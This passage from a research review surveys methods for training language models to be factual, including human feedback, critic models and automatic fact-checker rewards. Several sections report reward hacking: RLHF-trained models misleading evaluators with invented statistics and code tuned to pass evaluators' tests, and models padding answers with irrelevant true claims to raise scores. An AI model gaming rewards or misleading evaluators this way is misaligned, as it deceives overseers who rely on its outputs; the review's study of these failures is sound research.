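Suppose q is 0.2, roughly the ratio of the two rates in the table's middle row. If raters who miss the error choose at random, s is 0.5 and the false answer wins 40% of the time, so the reward model still learns to score the true answer higher. But if the false answer sounds more confident and s rises to 0.7, it wins 56% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it higher instead. Collecting more ratings of the same kind only makes the estimate of the raters' preference more precise.

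Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a response seemed and how highly people rated it. This doesn't prove that assertiveness caused the high ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses got similar ratings. They call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in many other ways.

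### Training a model on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators didn't know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

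The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

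| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. An evaluator error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

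Before training, the reading model often argued for one answer and then defended the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one example about open-access publishing, it backed the wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. GopherCite's constrained sampling would block invented quotations, but the trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support wrong answers.

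The programming model learned to write tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. One of its programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for the problem, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. But it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier program often failed the first one.

Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the task and reward, so a few people can't account for the result. Evaluators also spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as on outputs from before training. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, was responsible.

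The three-minute limit matters more, because most people need around a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage. The reading task therefore measures how well a model persuades people who can't check its answer properly. Evaluators would probably make fewer mistakes with more time, but Hosking's crowdworkers were about as rushed, and many raters work in similar conditions. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters, and evaluators only marked answers right or wrong. Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit.

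### Marking where the error is

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced such a method. Raters read a question, several Wikipedia passages and a model's answer, then highlighted each error and chose its type. A statement counted as a factual error if the passages contradicted it or didn't mention it, even if it was true.

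The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of three groups of errors. The last column shows how often two raters agreed on whether a piece of text contained that kind of error.

| Error | Unit of text | Weight | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 0.3 | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 0.5 | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 | 85% |

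In ordinary RLHF, the model gets one score at the end of its answer. Here, it gets a score at the end of each unit. The reward for token t is

r(t) = Σₖ Σⱼ 1[t ends unit j of type k] · wₖ · Rₖ(j) − β log[P(t)/P₀(t)].

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the weight from the table. For the first two error types, Rₖ is +1 if the reward model finds no error and −1 if it finds one. For missing information, Rₖ is a score for the whole answer. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose probability for the token is P₀.

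Suppose an answer about the Ostrey Viaduct reads "The viaduct opened in 1874. It carries one track." Both sentences are relevant, but the first is false. If the reward models classify both correctly, the first sentence scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the second scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, before the score for missing information and the penalty. Training can therefore discourage the false sentence without discouraging the true one.

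Padding can still raise the total under the same arithmetic, because a short sentence that is irrelevant but supported by the passages earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers became about three-quarters longer, and the model copied large amounts of text from the passages.

Doubling the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter and reduced the share of sentences that the factual reward model accepted from 86% to 76%. Shorter answers were less accurate here, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' biographies, probably because the longer answers took more of their text from the passages. The effect of length on factual precision thus depends on where a model gets its extra sentences.

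The researchers compared their method with ordinary RLHF, using the same raters and a similar number of training questions. Both methods started from T5-large, a small model even in 2023, fine-tuned on 1,000 human answers. The factual reward model accepted 74.9% of sentences from the starting model, 78.1% after ordinary RLHF and 81.6% after the new method. The new method had an advantage on this measure because it was trained against the same reward model. However, raters who checked answers to 200 questions also found fewer factual errors in its output. When raters chose the better answer overall, the new method won 61 of the 200 comparisons, lost 49 and tied the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

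Detailed labels were also easier for a reward model to predict. The model trained on overall preferences matched the rater's choice 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The one trained to compare answers for missing information was right 70.9% of the time. The factual reward model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, but about two-thirds of its training sentences had no error, so a model that marked every sentence as error-free would also have scored fairly well. Its mistakes were often on sentences that rephrased the passages instead of copying them.

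### Explaining and correcting errors

A highlighted span shows where an error is but not what to write instead. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) also asked raters to correct the errors. Their dataset, DeFacto, covers 2,561 summaries that PEGASUS, a summarization model, generated from news articles. For each summary, the rater decided whether the article supported everything in it, explained the decision and selected a sentence from the article as evidence. If there was an error, the rater also classified it, wrote an instruction for fixing it (for example, to remove or replace some information) and edited the summary with as few changes as possible.

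Raters found errors in 71% of the summaries. In one example, an article reported that the BBC had denied faking a scene in which snakes chase an iguana. The summary said the scene was from *Planet Earth II*, which the article never mentioned, so the rater removed the title. The edit made the summary better supported by the article, but it removed a true detail, since the scene did appear in that series.

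Liu and colleagues used these labels to train models that correct summaries. They measured the results with DAE, an automatic score for how well an article supports a summary.

| Summary | DAE score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.704 |
| Edited by a model without instructions | 0.835 |
| Edited by a model that also writes an explanation | 0.867 |
| Edited by a model following another model's instructions | 0.859 |
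| Edited by a model following a rater's instructions | 0.904 |
| Edited by a rater | 0.905 |

The model did almost as well as the raters when a person told it what to fix. Without that help, it did better if it had also learned to explain the error. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding and diagnosing errors rather than correcting them. People who reviewed 100 instructions from the trained model judged 39% useful and another 31% partly useful. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5, which had no training on DeFacto, how to correct summaries that contained errors, it answered 23.9% of the time that no edits were necessary.

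Raters miss errors even when they have the article in front of them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that numerous errors were missing from DeFacto's labels. Some of the explanations were vague or incomplete, and others merged several errors into one. The paper's annotators had to separate and rewrite the explanations before they could serve as a benchmark. DeFacto's raters had passed a qualification test and were checking short summaries, so raters of longer answers are likely to miss errors too. A model trained on these labels learns to treat the missed errors as acceptable.

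### Turning corrections into preferences

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used corrections to train a model that describes images. Here, a hallucination is a statement that doesn't match the picture, such as a mention of a chair that isn't there. Annotators corrected the wrong parts of about 1,400 responses by Muffin, an image-describing model. After editing, the responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections.

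Each corrected response and its original then formed a preference pair for DPO. The two share most of their wording, so a confident tone or pleasing structure can't explain why one is better. The answers in an ordinary pair may differ in dozens of ways, so the model needs many examples to learn which difference mattered.

Yu and colleagues also gave the corrected words extra weight. Standard DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Their version uses a weighted average:

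log π(y) = (1/N) [Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ Σ log p(corrected tokens)],

where γ is 5 and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. If 6 of a response's 60 tokens are corrections, their share of the total weight rises from 10% to 36%.

On a test of 146 prompts, the share of responses that described an object wrongly fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, which is the 34.8% relative reduction that Yu and colleagues give in their summary. The share with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 26%, so most responses still contained at least one.

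Half of that overall improvement came before the researchers used the corrections, when they fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, an existing set of questions and human answers about images. This lowered the rate to 65.1% but didn't reduce object errors, so the improvement there came from the later training. The extra weight on corrected words made little difference. Standard DPO, without that weighting, reached 57.5%, and the two-point gap amounts to about three responses.

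Corrections also seemed to require less data. Trained on 200 corrections, the model hallucinated about as often as a version trained on some 2,200 overall preferences from another project. The two datasets differed in more than the type of label, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much less data corrections need.

The trained model made object errors in 21.9% of its responses, about the same as the 22.6% for GPT-4V, OpenAI's image model at the time. But GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response, so it was probably more accurate per object. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on GPT-4V's more detailed descriptions, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects as before, and the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. The descriptions included details that the weaker model couldn't reliably detect, so it learned to supply them whether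 or not they were in the image. Correcting a model's own answers mostly avoids this problem, because the text stays close to what the model can already produce.

### Giving raters a critic

Highlighting and correction both depend on the rater finding the error. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to help with that. Their system, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer, quotes the parts it finds faulty and comments on them. The researchers trained it mainly on computer code, in four steps:

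1. Contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one.
2. Models write several critiques of the code. Contractors rate them on whether they catch the bug, whether they invent problems, and how helpful they are overall.
3. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score well.
4. In use, the system generates 28 critiques and returns the one with the highest reward plus a bonus for each passage it quotes.

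Inserting bugs first makes the ratings more reliable, because contractors who already know about a bug only have to check whether a critique mentions it. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automatic tests, and the researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less about critiques of ordinary code.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT itself had produced, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues say the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they lacked some relevant knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries.

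The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique deleted many of its comments and added few of their own. Their edited critiques caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, though still more than contractors working without it. A larger bonus in the fourth step makes the critic catch more real bugs but also invent more. The researchers don't know which balance produces the best training data.

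They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted a convincing but mistaken critique, much as Wen's evaluators accepted convincing wrong answers. Even so, the first raters had evidently missed some serious problems.

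McAleese and colleagues showed that raters find more errors with a critic's help. They didn't test whether an assistant trained on those ratings makes fewer errors, because training one would have been too expensive. Raters can run code to test an alleged bug, but they need a source to check an alleged factual error.

### Cost, agreement and expertise

Detailed labels needn't cost more than preferences. Wu and colleagues paid about $1.65 per question for either kind, and each took about six minutes. People either marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers in six pairs. Writing a full answer took them about 15 minutes.

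| Type of label | Cost and time | Agreement on factual errors | What raters checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist of errors in two responses (Hosking) | £0.60, under 3 minutes | 0.64 (Gwet's AC1) | Their own web searches |
| Errors marked in one answer (Wu) | $1.65, 6 minutes | 92% of sentences | Supplied passages |
| Explanation and correction of one summary (Liu) | $1.20 to $2.00, 6 to 10 minutes | 0.53 (Krippendorff's alpha) | The source article |

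The agreement figures can't be ranked against each other because the 92% includes agreement that would occur by chance, while the other two measures correct for chance in different ways. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Liu and colleagues found an alpha of 0.56 for errors that added information missing from the article, but only 0.19 for errors that misrepresented what the article said. Raters can catch an added name by searching the article for it, but to catch a distortion they have to compare the meanings of the two texts.

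High agreement between raters doesn't prove that their labels are right, because they may all miss the same error. Hosking and colleagues describe an AC1 agreement score of 0.64 as good, but in their next experiment, crowdworkers recruited in much the same way missed most of the factual errors.

Developers can select more careful raters. Wu and colleagues reviewed about 70 qualification tests and chose 15 workers, and Liu and colleagues found that relatively few of their applicants qualified. But raters who pass a general test of care don't necessarily know medicine or law. Giving them documents helps when the relevant passage is easy to understand, but helps less when reading the document also takes expertise.

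More detailed labels require raters to know more. Anyone can state a preference between two answers about the Ostrey Viaduct, but a rater needs a page about the bridge to mark "1874" as unsupported, and that page must give the date for the rater to correct it to 1872. If it doesn't, the only safe correction is to delete the claim. DeFacto's raters usually deleted information that wasn't in the article, and their edited summaries were shorter on average than the originals. A model trained on such corrections may learn to omit claims more than to correct them.

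## Automatic fact-checkers as the source of the training signal

Checking answers by hand is too slow and expensive to supply all the data training needs. Min and colleagues' fact-checkers spent about nine minutes on each biography, at a cost of about $4. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) needed scores for 2,880 biographies. At the same rates, that would have taken about 430 hours and cost more than $11,000, so it used an automatic checker. On-policy reinforcement learning makes hand-checking even less practical, because the model keeps writing new answers and can't learn from them until they have scores.

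An automatic checker looks up every claim, however confident the answer sounds, but FActScore and VeriScore only count supported claims. A human rater can also notice that a true statement doesn't help answer the question, or that a web page looks unreliable. Different raters make different mistakes, some of which cancel out over many ratings, whereas a checker tends to repeat the same mistake, which the model can learn to exploit during training.

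### Ranking a model's own answers

Tian and colleagues call their method FactTune. It starts from a list of prompts, such as "Write me a paragraph biography of Mary Wollstonecraft", and needs no reference answers. The model writes ten biographies of each person, and a checker scores them. Any two biographies of the same person with different scores form a preference pair for DPO, with the higher-scoring one preferred. This gives up to 45 pairs per person, or nearly 13,000 for 288 people.

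The first of the two scoring methods tested was FActScore. The second uses no sources and scores a claim by how consistently a model answers the same question. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and the model answers it 20 times. Suppose 14 of the answers are 1955 and six are 1953. One version of the method scores the claim at 0.7, the share of the most common answer. Another scores it at 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is the chance that a randomly chosen answer is right if the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

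The question has to be specific, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could produce both "cello" and "basketball", making the model appear uncertain about a fact it can reliably recall. Both scores also measure the model's certainty about the question rather than the truth of the claim, so a biography that gives his birth year as 1953 scores the same as one that gives 1955. The method therefore favours answers about subjects on which the model is consistent, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

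The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's version, trained with RLHF for general conversation. The counts are averages per answer, and supported claims in the medical answers were counted only if they were also relevant to the question.

| Version | Biographies: supported / unsupported | Precision | Medical answers: supported / unsupported | Precision |
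|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 / 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 61.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
| FactTune with FActScore | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |
| FactTune with confidence scores | 11.7 / 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 70.6% |

In their summary, Tian and colleagues report error rates 53% lower than Llama-2-Chat's for biographies and 50% lower for medical questions. The medical figure matches the table, where the rate falls from 38.1% to 19.1%. The biography rate falls from 22.6% to 12.0%, a reduction of 47%. The new rate is 53% of the old one, so they may have given the share of errors that remained instead of the reduction.

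FactTune with FActScore produced slightly fewer supported claims per biography than Llama-2-Chat and more per medical answer, so it didn't lower the error rate just by cutting material. But the comparison favours FactTune, which was trained on these two kinds of question. Applying the method to Llama-2-Chat itself raised precision from 77.4% to 82.1% on biographies and from 61.9% to 66.7% on medical questions. These gains cut the error rates by about 21% and 13%, and they are probably a better guide to what a developer would gain by adding FactTune to an existing assistant.

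Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to train the model and to measure its improvement, so they also had people check 25 answers from each of several models based on the older Llama 1. People measured a gain of 26 points on biographies, where FActScore showed 25, and 18 points on medical questions, where FActScore showed 27. The samples are small, but they suggest that the improvement was real and that FActScore may have overstated it on medical questions. FactTune's answers also read less well, with GPT-4 judging them more fluent than those of the fine-tuned starting model in only 33 of 100 comparisons.

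### Why better answers can be worse training data

FactTune trains a model on text that it wrote itself. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that training on more accurate text from elsewhere gave worse results. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without retrieved passages, then used both sets as training data. The table shows how the resulting models did on biographies of 183 other people, with retrieval only in the second row.

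| Model | FActScore | Supported / unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Starting model with retrieved passages | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO on pairs of its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with retrieval to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

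Training on biographies written with retrieved passages made the model less accurate, even though the passages made the biographies themselves much more accurate. Lin and colleagues think this is because the biographies contained facts the model hadn't already learned. Suppose the model takes the Ostrey Viaduct's opening year, 1872, from a retrieved page and uses it in an answer. Fine-tuning on that answer without the page makes the model more likely to write "1872" when asked about this bridge, but also more likely to give an exact year when asked about a bridge it has learned nothing about.

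The difference was only about two points for supervised fine-tuning. It was much larger for DPO, probably because every pair rewarded the model for moving away from what it would normally write and towards details it couldn't supply. Lin and colleagues didn't test which facts the model knew beforehand, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

Answers written by people can cause the same problem. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The fine-tuned model had a FActScore of 44.7% on biographies, compared with 53.1% for the original model when given five example biographies. Longer biographies may explain some of this decline, since the fine-tuned model made about 48 claims per biography and the original about 29.

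FLAME trains on human answers only where they do no harm. The model first separates instructions that call for facts, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For the story, the model trains on the human answer. For the history of coffee, the researchers show the original model five human answers to similar instructions and have it write ten of its own, so that it can copy the style of the human answers while drawing on its own knowledge.

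The second stage is DPO with two sets of pairs. In one set, the model itself has judged which answer follows the instruction better. The other set covers only factual instructions and pairs the most accurate of several answers with the least accurate, as measured by an automatic checker with retrieval. Lin and colleagues discard a factual pair if the two answers differ by more than half a point on the five-point scale for following instructions, so the answers in each remaining pair differ mainly in accuracy.

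| Training of Llama 2 70B | FActScore on biographies | Supported / unsupported claims | Preferred to standard training (general instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50% |
| Standard fine-tuning, then factual pairs only | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 51.2% |

A GPT-4 model made the judgments in the last column. Training on factual pairs alone reduced errors, but it also reduced the number of supported claims and made the model less helpful. FLAME reduced errors while slightly increasing the number of supported claims. It also raised FActScore by six to seven points on two other sets of factual questions. More than half the claims in its biographies were still unsupported.

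### Scoring new answers during training

DPO's preference pairs stay fixed while the model changes. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) therefore used GRPO and scored new answers throughout training. They trained a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate thoughts before its answer. They had found that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, scored 10 and 13 points lower on precision than comparable models that answer directly. One possible reason is that developers had trained them mostly on mathematics and code.

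VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, far too long for this kind of training. The researchers cut that to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, with 32 specialized processors devoted to extracting and checking claims. For an answer with T claims, S of them supported, the reward is

r = S/(T + 1) + a·log(1 + S) + b·J.

The first term is close to factual precision. Adding 1 to T avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims, and it also slightly favours longer answers. One supported claim out of one scores 0.50 and 50 out of 50 scores 0.98, whereas both would score 1 under S/T.

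The second term rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. The logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before, so going from one supported claim to three adds as much to the reward as going from 24 to 49.

The third term, J, is needed because the other two do not depend on the question, so a model could score well on both by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to everything. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. To compute J, a copy of the starting model writes its own answer and compares it with the new one. J is 1 if the copy judges the new answer better and 0 otherwise.

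The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights on the terms. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| First term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
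| First and second (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| First and third (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second and third rows show reward hacking that the factuality scores can't detect. Adding the detail term raised precision and the number of supported claims, so F1@K would also favour that model. Yet GPT-4o preferred its answers least often. The researchers found that they contained many general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

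Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained their main model with only the first and third terms of the reward, leaving out the separate term for detail. This model reduced the share of unsupported claims from 55.0% to 31.9%. DPO reached almost the same precision (67.8%, compared with 68.1%), but GPT-4o chose the DPO model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

The trained model improved partly by being less specific. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model invented a founder and a yearly number of emergency visits. The trained model left out the founder and described the emergency department only as one of the busiest in the city. It also added correct details the starting model had omitted, such as the hospital's address.

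The evidence for these gains comes entirely from automatic evaluation. The researchers trained against their fast version of VeriScore and evaluated with the original, which uses different language models but follows the same procedure. They didn't have people check the answers, because of the cost. Amatya and colleagues retested five methods, including FLAME and this one, and couldn't fully reproduce the published results of any of them.

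### The arithmetic of padding

Suppose a new answer about the Ostrey Viaduct makes ten claims, of which eight are supported and two are false. The first term of the reward is 8/11, or 0.73. If the model then adds ten true statements about railway bridges in general, the term rises to 18/21, or 0.86, although both errors remain and the answer is harder to read.

Deleting the two errors would give 8/9, or 0.89, and correcting them would give 10/11, or 0.91. Both are better than padding with ten statements, but both require the model to identify the errors first. It can add safe statements about bridges without knowing which of its claims are wrong. Adding 16 raises the term as much as deleting both errors, and adding 22 raises it as much as correcting them.

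The detail term slightly increases the reward for padding. With a at 0.01, the ten additions raise it by about 0.007. The comparison with the starting model's answer discourages padding, but at a weight of 0.1 it doesn't always outweigh the gain. If the original answer wins that comparison and the padded one loses it, the original scores 0.73 + 0.10 = 0.83, which is still less than the padded answer's 0.86. If the model has already removed its errors, the same padding raises the first term only from 0.89 to 0.95, and losing the comparison lowers the reward by more than that. The third term therefore deters padding more effectively when the answer is already accurate.

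That protection seems to have stopped the worst padding, since GPT-4o preferred the main model's answers more than half the time. But a preference between whole answers can't show how many of the added claims were useful.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, removed partial credit. Their reward is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. The two viaduct answers would both score 0 if the documents contradicted at least one error in each, however many of their other claims were true.

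The checking model reads the whole answer alongside the most relevant passages, without splitting the answer into claims. The researchers collect up to ten web pages for each question before training, which saves searching later. Together, these let the system process two to four times as many answers as it could with a VeriScore reward.

The reward used by Chen, Asai and colleagues can give a score of 1 to an answer containing an invented claim if no document mentions the claim and so nothing contradicts it, although they describe the reward as requiring an answer to be entirely correct. Searches often fail to settle whether a claim is true, as happened for 42% of the claims that Song and colleagues checked. An advantage of this reward is that a failed search doesn't count against a true claim, whereas under VeriScore it would.

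The researchers also tested several compromises between the two kinds of reward, and each had problems. When they rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the model wrote more statements that were true but less relevant. When the checking model rated accuracy from 0 to 10, the trained model learned to write in styles that earned high ratings. A pass/fail reward based on a 50% VeriScore threshold was also sensitive to style.

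The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. The table gives the share of unsupported claims in long answers, averaged over biographies and a second set of factual prompts, along with scores on other abilities.

| Training | Unsupported claims | AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions) | Average of ten other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
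| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The ten tests, which include AlpacaEval, cover instruction following, general knowledge, reasoning and programming. Scores in mathematics and programming changed little under any method, probably because the training questions had little to do with either subject. The methods differed most on open-ended instructions, where the VeriScore reward lowered scores considerably and the all-or-nothing reward hardly lowered them at all.

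This comparison may be unfair to the earlier reward. The description of the VeriScore version mentions no relevance term, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found that answers become less useful without one. The researchers also planned to stop training if any of the ten scores fell by more than 10%, so they used the same tests to help decide how long to train and to show that skills were preserved.

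On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore made about 16 fewer wrong claims per biography without adding correct ones.

All-or-nothing scoring also favours short answers, because longer ones are more likely to contain at least one error. The main protection against this is the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened that penalty, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers. The model also earns the full reward for admitting that it doesn't know, and after training it declined to answer many short questions.

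The results also seem to depend on the model and the measure. In *Only Say What You Know*, training Qwen3-8B with either of the two rewards changed F1@K by less than half a point. On Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised it by more than six points.

### Weighting the penalty and delaying it

Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, faced the same problem when training a medical model. Their main reward comes from a checklist that scores the quality of each answer from 0 to 1. Rewarding this alone encouraged the model to add rarer clinical details, which increased errors. The obvious remedy is to subtract the share of claims that are wrong, but they identify two ways for a model to exploit that:

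- It can add correct statements of little value, which increases the total number of claims and lowers the share of errors. They call this redundancy-induced dilution.
- It can write shorter, more cautious answers to avoid the penalty, even when the patient needs detail. They call this penalty-induced conservatism.

Their reply to dilution has two parts. The software groups claims with nearly the same meaning and counts each group once, so repeating a true statement in other words gains nothing. It then gives each remaining claim a weight w, meant to make errors in a central diagnosis cost more than errors in marginal remarks. The penalty is

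F = −(total weight of refuted or uncertain claims)/(total weight of all claims).

A claim's weight is its greatest similarity in meaning to any sentence in the answer. This is an odd measure of importance because it doesn't involve the question. A claim from an irrelevant sentence closely resembles that sentence, so it can get nearly full weight. Grouping wouldn't remove the ten statements about railway bridges if they were all different, so they would still dilute the effect of the two errors. The table compares the factual part of each reward for the viaduct answer, assuming that Baichuan-M3's weights are equal and that the documents contradict the errors.

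| Version of the answer | Supported / total | S/(T + 1) | All-or-nothing | Baichuan-M3 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8/10 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Ten true, irrelevant claims added | 18/20 | 0.86 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Errors deleted | 8/8 | 0.89 | 1 | 0 |
| Errors corrected | 10/10 | 0.91 | 1 | 0 |
| One safe claim | 1/1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns treat a single safe claim as no worse than a full, corrected answer. Baichuan-M3 deals with this through the checklist and a gate that controls the strength of the penalty. If Q is the checklist score, the total reward is

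r = Q + λF, where λ = σ(50(Q − 0.85)).

For a poor answer with Q at 0.75, λ is below 0.01 and errors are barely penalized. λ rises to 0.5 when Q is 0.85 and to above 0.99 when Q is 0.95. The model can therefore learn to give good medical answers before the penalty makes it cautious. An answer with one safe claim avoids the penalty but would presumably score poorly on the checklist.

As a side effect, the gate can lower the reward for an answer that does better on the checklist. Suppose a fifth of an answer's claims, by weight, are wrong. If its checklist score rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the penalty rises much faster than the score, and the total reward falls from about 0.78 to 0.72. Training would then favour the answer with the lower checklist score, even though it is no more accurate. The effect disappears when no more than 8% of claims are wrong, which was roughly the rate before the researchers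 added the factual penalty.

| Version | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factual penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| With the gated, weighted penalty | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

HealthBench is a set of medical conversations that a language model grades against doctors' criteria. The penalty roughly halved both kinds of error and lowered the HealthBench score by about one point. In a separate experiment, a fixed penalty without the gate or weights reduced errors by a similar amount but lowered the score much more. This result supports the design as a whole, but it doesn't show that the weights prevent dilution, because Dou and colleagues changed the gate and the weights together.

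Checking claims quickly enough for training also made the checker less reliable. GPT-5 was too slow at extracting claims, so the researchers trained a small model to do it, which found only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 did. They also stored earlier verdicts and reused them for claims with similar meanings, which cut searches by about 85%. However, this matching can treat two claims as equivalent when they differ only in the dose of a drug. The researchers used GPT-5 and live searches for the final evaluation, so these shortcuts affected the training but not how the reported error rates were measured.

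## What an independent reproduction of five training methods found

The developers of these training methods tested their own work, and each group chose its own starting model, questions and scoring. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five such methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the reinforcement learning method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. They rebuilt each one as closely as they could in its original setup, then trained all five on the same model and scored the results in the same way. They could not fully reproduce the published results of any method, and none gave a substantial gain on the common test.

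### Rebuilding each method

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | FActScore on biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME | Preferred to standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, released model | Change in F1@100 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
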